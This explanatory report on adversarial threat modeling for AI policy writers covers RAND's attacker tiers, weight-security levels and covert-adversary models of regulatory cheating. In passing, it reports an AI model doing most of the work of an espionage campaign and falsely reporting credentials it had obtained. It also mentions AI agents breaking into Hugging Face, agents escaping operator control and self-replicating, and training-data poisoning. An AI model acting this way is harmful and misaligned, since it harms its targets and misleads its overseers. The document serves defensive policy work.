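# Adversarial Threat Modeling as a Skill for AI Policy Writers

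## What is a threat model?

A threat model is a written statement of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, what resources and motives the attacker has, and how the protection could fail. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers write a threat model before they choose defenses. The term has recently spread to artificial intelligence (AI), both to the companies that build AI systems and to the people who write rules for them, and has gained a second meaning in the process.

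### The parts

An asset is the thing being protected. *Your Security Plan*, a guide for the general public by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses a house as its example. The assets might be jewelry, passports or photographs, and the adversaries might be burglars, roommates or guests. A roommate can steal without breaking in. Security engineers call someone who misuses legitimate access in this way an insider.

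An attacker is anyone who would gain from defeating the protection. That includes burglars and foreign spies, but also a company that files a false report with its regulator. The attacker on a rule is often the party it binds, which is probably the least familiar part of the idea for policy readers.

A useful description of an attacker covers capability, budget, access and motive, since "hackers" could mean a bored teenager or an intelligence agency. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI models, describes an attacker under six headings: technical skill, existing knowledge of the subject, how well organized the group is, available infrastructure, money, and the time over which it can work. The taxonomy draws partly on the tiers of attacker that RAND, an American research institute, defined for thefts of AI models. All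 six headings are capacities, so they leave out motive. EFF's guide shows why motive also belongs in the description. A mobile phone provider can access all of a customer's data, but it is unlikely to post that data online to ruin the customer's reputation. Someone who looked only at capability would spend a lot of effort defending against this unlikely threat.

A threat model also includes attack vectors, the different ways an attacker could get at the asset. An attacker may use one that the defender didn't prepare for. In *The Internet Threat Model*, an excerpt from a 2001 book on encryption, the security engineer Eric Rescorla imagines someone who keeps confidential papers in an unbreakable safe. An intruder plants a video camera in the office and reads the papers whenever the owner takes them out, without ever having to open the safe.

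Only after all this does the designer plan the defense and list the attacks it will not try to stop. Newcomers tend not to expect this list, but Rescorla treats it as essential because nearly every system is vulnerable to something, and designers who try to counter every possible threat end up in deadlock. Rescorla's rule is to add security only until its cost matches the expected risk.

Internet engineering offers an example of such a decision. According to Rescorla, designers of internet protocols typically assume that an attacker has nearly complete control of the line between two computers and can read, alter, insert or delete any message. They also assume that neither computer is compromised, because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult when the attacker controls one of the machines. They conventionally leave aside attacks that simply cut off communication, which they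 consider important but too hard to prevent. Farrell (2019) notes that a written threat model of this kind is a formal part of the process at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Students also learn to work from one. Brown CSCI 1660's *Threat Model*, from a university security course, specifies that the adversary cannot touch a legitimate user's machine and will not flood the servers with traffic, so students need not defend against either.

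Writing the exclusions down also lets readers check the designer's assumptions against the news. This matters because an estimate of the attacker can turn out wrong. Rescorla describes how an attack that everyone thought impractical can prove simple, leaving a window of vulnerability open until designers adjust.

### One bicycle, two thieves

People make informal threat models all the time. A Freedom of the Press Foundation lesson for student journalists introduces the subject with the example of choosing how and where to lock a bicycle.

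Suppose a commuter leaves a £400 bicycle at a rack outside a café for 15 minutes. The attacker is a passer-by who wants a ride home, has no tools, budget or plan, and will probably abandon the bicycle afterward. *The Problem of Bicycle Theft*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, calls such thieves joyriders and notes that they take any type of bicycle. The passer-by can only ride off on an unlocked bicycle or lift a badly locked one over the top of a short post. Almost any lock that secures the frame to something solid will prevent this. BikeRadar's *Sold Secure bike lock ratings explained* recommends Bronze-rated locks, the lowest of four grades, for café stops like this one because they keep an opportunist from walking away with the bicycle, though they won't withstand an experienced thief. Such a lock deals with a large part of the problem, since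 most stolen bicycles either had no lock or had one that took little force to break, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

With the same bicycle, rack and quarter of an hour, the attacker could instead be someone who steals for cash and carries a cordless angle grinder under a jacket. Guy Kesteven reports in *Group test*, a review for the charity Cycling UK, that such grinders cut through most locks in seconds. Kesteven tested one on six locks designed to resist them, with a limit of five minutes each. The grinder got through one side of the lightest lock after 66 seconds of cutting and a change of disc. After five minutes and three discs, it had cut about a tenth of the way through one side of the toughest.

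The commuter could buy the toughest lock, but it costs £270, roughly two-thirds of what the bicycle is worth, and weighs 2.4 kilograms. Cycling UK (2023) suggests the cheaper option of leaving the good bicycle at home and riding a tatty secondhand one. This reduces the thief's motive but not the thief's capability. It also does nothing to deter the passer-by, who only wants to get home and will take any bicycle. The right defense against one attacker can be nearly useless against another, and it isn't always a stronger one.

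Kesteven thinks any lock will fail given enough time and cutting discs, and one of the sturdier models in the test would have taken about 40 minutes to cut through completely. The commuter can reasonably ignore a thief with 40 undisturbed minutes when stopping at a café, but doing so is risky when leaving the bicycle at a station overnight.

Sold Secure, the British company that grades the locks, uses the name Diamond for both its top motorcycle and e-bike grade and its top pedal-cycle grade. It lists angle grinders among the tools for the motorcycle and e-bike grade, but describes the pedal-cycle grade as equal only to the second-highest motorcycle grade. Kesteven tested the locks with a grinder because a Diamond rating alone did not settle how they would fare against one. The lock that gave way in 66 seconds has a Diamond rating. A cyclist who buys "the highest rating" without asking which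 attacker the testers had in mind may get protection against a different attacker from the one they face.

### Four questions

The commuter reasoned informally. For teams that need to do this together, the most widely used outline is probably that of Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out the questions in fixed wording:

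1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack chose the plain wording "What can go wrong?" over any question containing the word "threat" because technical people get caught up arguing about what counts as one. He avoids the word "fix" in the third question because fixing is only one possible answer. A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. For the bicycle, that would mean buying a better lock, taking the bus, buying insurance or doing nothing. Shostack counts a decision *not* to act, with its reason, as a proper result. For example, a company might consider collecting pictures of identity cards at signup, realize that it would have to secure data it never uses again, and drop the idea.

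The fourth question is slightly disputed. In the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, fifteen practitioners, including Braiterman, Shostack and Marcil, ask whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this suits beginners but finds it hard to say what "good enough" would be over the long run.

Shostack maintains that the questions apply to anything from crossing a busy street to making a corporate decision. Nothing in them requires a computer, so they are a plausible tool for a policy office. However, they don't mention an attacker, so someone drafting a reporting rule could answer "What can go wrong?" with "companies may find the form confusing" and never consider that companies may lie on the form.

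### Two meanings in AI

In AI the phrase "threat model" has two uses, and people slide between them without notice.

In one sense of the term, used by security engineers, a threat model describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

The other is a story of how AI could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. *Threat Models*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, defines the term as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The page takes its fuller definition from the researcher Rohin Shah, whose slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, split a threat model into a "development model" of how people come to build a very powerful AI system and a "risk model" of how that system leads to catastrophe. The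 threat models listed in a 2026 blog post, *Evolution of my AI safety threat models*, include AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, a gradual loss of human influence, and deliberate misuse, and only the last of these involves a human attacker.

Stories of harm are worth writing, and some risks can't be described any other way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lays out several as chains of hazard, event and consequence. In one, energy-hungry data centers increase the use of carbon-intensive power, which damages the environment. This chain has no attacker, so asking about an attacker's budget would make no sense. Official usage covers both meanings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modeling as a process for identifying vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how it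 could be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm."

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), a report from an AI industry body, describes threat modeling as working out how various threat actors might use advanced AI to do harm, and mapping the pathways to that harm. A company writes down the sequence of steps in a cyberattack, states its assumptions about the tools and skills each step needs, and looks for the steps where attackers usually get stuck. It then tests whether its model would help them past those steps. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its risk thresholds based on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

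The attacker in these documents has a skill level, and the choice of attacker affects the result. According to the Forum, company frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled people whom AI might make dangerous. They generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from the tools, which is a defensible reason to exclude them.

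The attacker in a company's threat model is also an outsider who misuses the product. The Forum's threat actors range from novices to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced hacking groups. They don't include a company that quietly bends its own framework to ship a product on time. A document can therefore contain a long, careful section headed "threat model" without covering who would cheat on the rule it proposes.

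### What AI policy tries to control

Much AI policy concerns a few technical objects, including model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting or running a finished model is far cheaper. Weights are worth stealing because whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but Rescorla reported in 2026 that the developers of the most capable models all kept theirs secret.

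AI chips are processors specialized for the enormous amount of arithmetic that training requires. Computing power, or "compute," is the amount of that arithmetic a developer can do or has done. Governments are interested in both partly because chips are physical goods that officials can hope to count, unlike model weights, which are stored as a file. Some rules and company frameworks use a model's training compute as a rough proxy for its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute thresholds the most straightforward kind to measure, but cautions that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

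Verification means checking from outside whether a party is doing what it declared. If a government promises not to train models above a certain size, verification is how other governments find out whether it has kept the promise. The party under inspection may also be the attacker. Many proposals overlook this possibility because they rest on a compliance assumption, which is the premise, stated or not, that the people a rule binds will follow it and report truthfully.

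This report uses "AI policy writers" to mean everyone who writes such proposals, including researchers at think tanks, legislative staff, officials in ministries and regulators, and the policy teams of AI companies. Some are engineers, and many trained in law, economics or political science. The report tests the thesis that adversarial threat modeling is the skill they most often lack.

Examples of proposals that don't account for cheating would show that the gap exists. Showing that it is the *most common* gap would require comparing it with others, such as weak technical knowledge or poor judgment about what a legislature will pass. Rescorla, writing for policy makers, also thinks it is hard to tell effective AI measures from useless or harmful ones, but he attributes this to the technology being complex and changing fast. If that is the main problem, a policy writer could learn to think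 about attackers and still get the policy wrong.

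## How do tiered attacker categories work?

A tier scheme defines a few levels of attacker once, with numbers attached, so that others can cite a tier instead of describing an attacker from scratch. This also reduces ambiguity, since two officials who both write "a well-resourced hacking group" may have very different groups in mind. Nuclear regulators have long used a similar idea, the "design basis threat" that a plant must be able to repel. For AI, RAND (2024) built such a scheme in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of what it would take to prevent theft of the most capable models' weights.

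RAND wanted a common reference because companies that write their own threat models can disagree widely about what counts as secure. That may not matter much when a company risks only its own money, but it does when a theft would harm the public. AI companies' voluntary safety policies often set security requirements by naming the attackers a model should be safe from, so a regulator who reads one needs to know how capable an attacker the company means.

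The researchers defined five tiers of attacker and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They then estimated how likely each tier would be to succeed with each method, and used the estimates to set five levels of defense. They relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half of these experts worked, or had once worked, at the kind of company whose security the scheme would measure. They probably know the systems best, but they also have a stake in what counts as adequate security.

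### The five tiers

RAND calls the tiers operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5.

| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
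| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
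| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

From the lowest category to the highest, headcount grows a thousandfold and budget a millionfold. These figures are benchmarks for capability, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, even if it involves four attackers or 40.

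The tiers classify operations, and one organization can run operations in several tiers. A capable hacking group's low-priority attacks are OC2 operations, even if the group could do more with greater effort. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. It is therefore more useful for a policy writer to ask how much effort China would put into a particular target than whether China is OC5.

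### What the scale leaves out

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND combines all five into one scale. Attackers in each tier have all the capacities of those in the tiers below. A system that can withstand OC4 should therefore also withstand OC1 to OC3, so a legislator can specify the required security in a bill with a single number.

Tiers poorly describe attackers who are strong in some areas and weak in others. A billionaire with no technical staff, for example, has an OC5 budget but OC1 skills. The threat actor taxonomy that uses six separate headings could describe the billionaire more accurately, but it has no single number to cite. RAND advises picking the tier that fits best and then adjusting the defenses wherever the expected attacker differs from it.

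Insiders fit the tiers least neatly. RAND put them in OC3 with crime syndicates because robust protection against either costs about the same, although a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise and the specific measures overlap only in part. A small AI company that knows only the tier numbers might decide that freelance hackers are its worst enemies, choose OC2, and so leave its own employees out of the threat model. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that defends itself only to that standard.

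Each tier also has a title and a list of typical actors, such as well-resourced terrorist organizations under OC3. These are illustrations, and the tier's definition overrides them, so a terrorist group with one self-taught hacker and $800 belongs in OC1. Classifying attackers by the definition becomes important once AI can do some of the hackers' work.

None of the definitions mentions motive. RAND introduced it at the next stage, when the experts estimated which attacks each tier could carry out.

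### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it, for example by finding a forgotten backup copy. The other five are attacks on AI software and models, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which means working through people, for example by bribery or extortion.

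RAND looked for evidence that attackers had used each vector successfully in the real world. Where it found none, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to real cases that had never become public. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts then rated each vector for each tier from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for objections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores aren't strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also threw out opinions that contradicted the evidence,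 such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out several times.

These are eight of the 38 vectors. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a side-channel attack extracts secrets from a machine's sounds, radio signals or power use.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
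| Exploiting flaws in software the company hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of tricking an employee. But a lone professional with $10,000 is very unlikely to succeed with bribery, while a syndicate is likely to.

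Each score is only the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic protections. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them, because a real theft would usually combine several attack vectors. The score reflects the actor in the tier who is best at that attack, which matters in OC3 because insiders and syndicates have different strengths.

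The scores reflect motive as well as ability, because RAND asked whether the attacker would actually go through with the attack, given the costs and risks. This probably explains the score of 2 for a military takeover at OC5. The strongest armies could surely seize an office building, but few governments would accept the consequences. Including willingness makes the scores more realistic but harder to update. A government at war might accept risks it would refuse in peacetime, and a reader can't tell how much of a low score reflects inability rather than reluctance.

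RAND picks out eight vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to states. In its score table, these are:

- hidden weaknesses that someone deliberately builds into security products
- reconstruction of a model's weights from its answers
- side-channel attacks
- getting past physical access controls
- defeating tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-ins
- planted job candidates
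- leverage over the whole organization, for example through an investment

Military takeover is a ninth, but it rises above the minimum score only at OC5.

Most of the eight depend more on patience, physical presence or political influence than on clever programming. RAND's historical examples are mostly the work of intelligence agencies. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the machines it sold. The CIA also listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. A rule that only required AI companies to keep their software up to date would not prevent either kind of attack.

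### From scores to security levels

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe a system that can probably hold off the attacker tier with the same number. The researchers assigned each defensive measure to a level by finding the lowest tier that scores above 1 on the attack vector the measure guards against. A single zero-day scores 2 at OC2, so by this rule defenses against zero-days begin at SL2. Planted job candidates first score above 1 at OC4, so defenses against them begin at SL4.

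The researchers then worked with the experts to adjust the results, partly so that one failed defense would not expose the weights. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four, and SL5 for eight.

A company meets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and requiring more than a password to log in. SL2 mostly means applying standard security measures thoroughly, such as keeping the weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3 the company cuts the number of people who can access the weights and sets up a program to detect insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, as well as checks on investors. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when the company is using them to serve customers.

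In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running finished models in strict isolation, which engineers could build today with proven technology. But the design allows little connectivity, no software changes and very limited physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it doesn't solve the problem for a company that serves the public online.

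RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate defenses and says explicitly that they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A legislator who turned SL3 into a legal checklist would be using it in a way RAND did not intend. RAND worried that overly prescriptive frameworks can distract from a particular organization's needs.

The cutoff between feasible and infeasible attacks is also looser than it looks. RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible when it assigns defenses to levels, but a score of 1 covers any chance up to 20%. Suppose that an attack has only a 2% chance of success per attempt, and that attackers make 100 independent attempts. If *p* is the chance of success each time and *n* the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

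1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attack with a 2% chance of success has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. RAND also notes that the overall likelihood of success rises when attackers in a tier make many attempts.

The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Attacks on a hundred different companies may be close to independent, but a hundred attacks on one server are not, because if the first fails for lack of a flaw to exploit, the others will probably fail too, and the defender may notice and block the attacker. So while a company needs to know its own chance of a break-in, a regulator setting a standard for a whole industry has to consider every attempt against every firm in it.

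### Why the price of an attack misleads

People often judge whether an attack is realistic by estimating its cost. RAND gives the example of an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code on someone else's computer through a flaw in the Chrome browser. If the attacker would gain less than that, it seems reasonable to assume nobody will try.

This works tolerably well for a criminal who has to buy the flaw for a single job, but badly for states, because they develop such tools once and use them repeatedly. If an intelligence agency used the $500,000 flaw in 100 operations, the average cost would be $5,000 per operation. Once the tool exists, each additional attack could cost even less.

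Zero-days can stay usable for years. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for individual zero-days, and cites an earlier RAND study in which the median zero-day went five years before an outsider discovered it. But every attack that uses one gives defenders a chance to find and repair the flaw. A state may therefore save its best zero-days for targets it cares about because it risks losing them, a risk that market prices don't show.

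States can also obtain zero-days without buying them. According to RAND, Chinese law requires that newly found flaws be disclosed to the state before the software's maker hears of them, and the government reportedly uses this information in attacks. Defenders have to do more against an attacker with more zero-days. Monitoring software and a few backup defenses may stop someone with two zero-days but fail against someone with 50.

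The same caution applies to the dollar figures in the tiers. An OC4 team spends up to $10 million on the specific operation, on top of the infrastructure it already has. Comparing that $10 million with a company's annual security budget leaves out much of what the attacker has paid for. A policy meant to make theft unprofitable will probably deter criminals well before it deters states.

### Where the experts agreed

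The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, where public evidence is plentiful. They differed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, and most of all about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. They broadly agreed that nobody knew the answer for attacks specific to AI. They also agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that countering them deserves serious effort.

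The experts split the same way over defenses. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company cannot protect its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered this limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

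Secrecy probably accounts for part of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, estimates based on known attacks will be too low, and RAND concludes that its own assessment may understate the threat. The argument is plausible, but someone without access to classified information cannot check it. A policy writer can treat the lower three tiers as fairly well established and the upper two as informed judgment, although the national security case for protecting weights depends mainly on the upper two.

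RAND also mostly assumed that the state attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden. It expects defense to be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations.

### Stealing ideas instead of files

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's five tiers to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are much harder to secure than model weights, which are unusually convenient to guard because they are one enormous file.

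The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, too much to memorize or read out over the phone, but an idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the study pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard call or a conversation at a party.

The researchers identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

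- former employees, who carry what they know to their next job
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation toward what the target knows
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives away secrets

A photograph of a whiteboard could be enough to steal an idea, but it would rarely help anyone steal a file of several terabytes, except as one step in a complicated operation.

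To score the vectors, the researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. They also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants gave each vector a yes-or-no rating, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. The panel was smaller than the one in 2024. Only three of its members had expertise in human intelligence attacks, so some scores may depend on a few well-informed people.

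Human intelligence was nonetheless the participants' main concern. They worried about bribery and planted employees, but also about staff who accidentally reveal sensitive information in conference talks and casual conversations. Technical controls can't do much to prevent these accidental leaks. AI researchers work in a culture that values openness, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

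The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees, and tampering with the outside software that a company builds into its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to the defender's human and process failures. Someone with $1,000 needs little skill to use a password that an engineer has left in public code.

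In RAND's 2024 table, an amateur scored only 1 for compromising outside code that a company builds into its products. In the 2026 assessment, these software supply chain attacks scored highly at every tier. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two panels considered different assets, with the later one including researchers' laptops as well as guarded servers. But they do show that naming a tier is not enough, since the same amateur can be harmless to one asset and dangerous to another in the same building.

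Defending ideas is also harder on the people who have them. The central method is compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest level, measures include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on the protected ideas, and living quarters on site. Some of the experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money. Most of the experts with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. A policy office's threat model may therefore depend on which group it consults.

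### What AI does to the tiers

RAND defined its tiers by the number of people involved and their skill, but AI can increasingly supply both labor and skill. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude AI model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points in each intrusion. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. The case suggests that a given operation now needs fewer people than RAND's definitions imply, though it doesn't show an amateur moving up the scale, since the group apparently had state backing.

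Evidence about skill followed in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations got access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

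In RAND's 2024 table, finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1 for an amateur and 4 for a crime syndicate. RAND put an asterisk beside attacks whose nature it thought could change very rapidly. These include social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific vectors, but not zero-days.

The tier definitions stay accurate longer than the scores. They work by comparison, so an amateur whose AI does the work of ten experienced professionals is running an OC3 operation, even if the list of typical actors suggests otherwise. Assumptions about who belongs in each tier and how many such attackers there are go out of date. A policy that treats OC3 attacks as rare because crime syndicates are rare could become wrong even if the tiers don't change. A rule that cites a tier would be safer if it included the full definition and gave the date of any scores it relied on.

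AI also creates more attackers whose abilities are too uneven for a single scale to describe well. It can improve an amateur's hacking skills, but it doesn't provide legal cover, a team for an armed break-in or an employee who has earned trust over years. Most of the eight vectors that separate states from everyone else still depend on resources like these. An amateur with a strong model may therefore look like OC3 or higher in network attacks but remain OC1 in every other kind.

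Hacking alone can still do a great deal of damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, considers how much the economic risk from worms would grow if AI let a wider range of actors develop elite exploits. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves, and the paper covers those that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. GovAI estimates that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry could have done far more damage if an accidental kill switch in its code had not halted it after seven hours.

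Money may remain a useful measure for longer than headcount. *Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report, argues that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power to run. It adds that this could favor attackers, who can concentrate their spending on one part of a system while defenders have to pay to examine all of it. Budgets would then still separate strong attackers from weak ones, but someone would have to keep revising the estimate of what $1,000 can buy.

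RAND has not revised the tiers. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged, but they added AI systems as a possible route of attack, for example when an in-house coding assistant reveals one team's secrets to another. That same month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the five tiers lists an AI system as the attacker. Headcount and budget are poor measures of such an attacker, since an agent that has escaped its operators' control could run many copies of itself and acquire more resources.

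## How hostile should a policy assume people to be?

RAND's tiers measure what an attacker can do and account for motive only indirectly, through the scores for each attack. This limitation matters more to a policy writer than to a security engineer. Any large AI company has the skill to falsify a report about its own training runs, so a capability tier can't separate the companies that would do it from those that wouldn't. Whether a company would do it depends on what it stands to gain or lose and whether it expects anyone to notice. Cryptographers and nuclear regulators faced this problem long before AI policy writers did, and their tools carry over fairly well.

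### Curious, covert or malicious

Cryptographers design protocols that let people who distrust one another calculate something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private data. The designer has to decide in advance how badly a participant might behave. An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest, follows every instruction but studies the messages it receives for things it isn't meant to learn. A malicious party may do anything. For years these were the two standard choices. Protection against honest-but-curious parties takes little computation but is weak, and few of the protocols that could withstand malicious parties were efficient enough to use.

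In 2007 the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate assumption in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert party is willing to cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell believe this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings, where nobody can assume honesty but the participants can't risk the embarrassment of exposure. They offer no data for this, though examples are easy to think of.

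| Party | Behavior | As a company | As a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious | Follows the rules but learns all it can from taking part | Files accurate reports, and studies whatever the regulator lets slip about competitors | Admits inspectors as agreed, and uses its own inspections abroad to collect trade secrets |
| Covert | Cheats when it expects not to get caught | Understates the size of a training run if nobody checks the figure | Plans a secret data center, but drops the plan if exposure looks likely |
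| Malicious | May break any rule, even if it gets caught | Releases a banned model because it will go bankrupt otherwise | Sabotages the monitoring equipment and accepts the sanctions |

A proposal that assumes compliance treats everyone as honest-but-curious at worst. It still needs to address confidentiality, since a company that never lies can misuse what it learns from an inspection scheme.

Aumann and Lindell considered defining a covert party as one whose messages look like an honest party's. They rejected the idea partly because a difference can exist in the data without anyone finding it. Their final definition requires the protocol itself to detect the cheating and announce who did it, without ever accusing an honest party. Similarly, an agency that collects thousands of pages of training logs is unlikely to catch a false one unless someone has the job, the time and the tools to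 check it against another source.

Aumann and Lindell call the guaranteed chance of detection the deterrence factor, ε. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. Someone who tampers with one copy has a one-in-two chance of getting caught. If there are ten copies and nine are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. The version with the weakest guarantee takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes honest-but-curious parties.

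Random checks can do something similar in regulation. An inspector who opens five of a company's ten training records at random has a one-in-two chance of finding a single false one, provided the falsehood is visible in the record. But this guarantees only a chance of detection, and a company that cheats without being caught still gets what it wanted.

### When cheating pays

How high does the chance of detection have to be? Let *p* be the chance that a cheater gets caught, *G* the gain from cheating, and *L* the loss if caught. Suppose that a cheater who gets caught also forfeits the gain. Then cheating pays on average when

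(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

and the break-even point is *p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A hypothetical company could gain $50 million by hiding a training run but would lose $200 million in fines and lost business if the regulator found out. Cheating would break even at a 20% chance of detection (50 / 250). At 10%, the company can expect to gain $25 million by cheating, and at 30% it can expect to lose $25 million. A regulator who catches even a third of such cheats should therefore be able to deter a company that reasons this way.

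Suppose the cheater is a state that values the same hidden training run at $5 billion, perhaps for military reasons, and the loss if caught is still $200 million. The break-even point rises to 5,000 / 5,200, or about 96%. An inspection program that catches half of all cheats would easily deter the company, but the state could still expect to gain $2.4 billion. To bring the state's break-even point back down to 20%, other countries would have to threaten it with a $20 billion loss.

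The state in this example may care about exposure as much as the company does, but it would still cheat at almost any realistic rate of detection. In practice, the policy writer has to treat it as malicious. Whether a party counts as covert or malicious depends partly on the stakes, so the same company could be covert about one rule and malicious about another.

For most rules that bind companies, assuming a covert party seems a sensible starting point. There are good reasons to assume a more hostile one when the gain from breaking the rule far exceeds any penalty, or when a single violation would do irreversible harm.

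### What the formula leaves out

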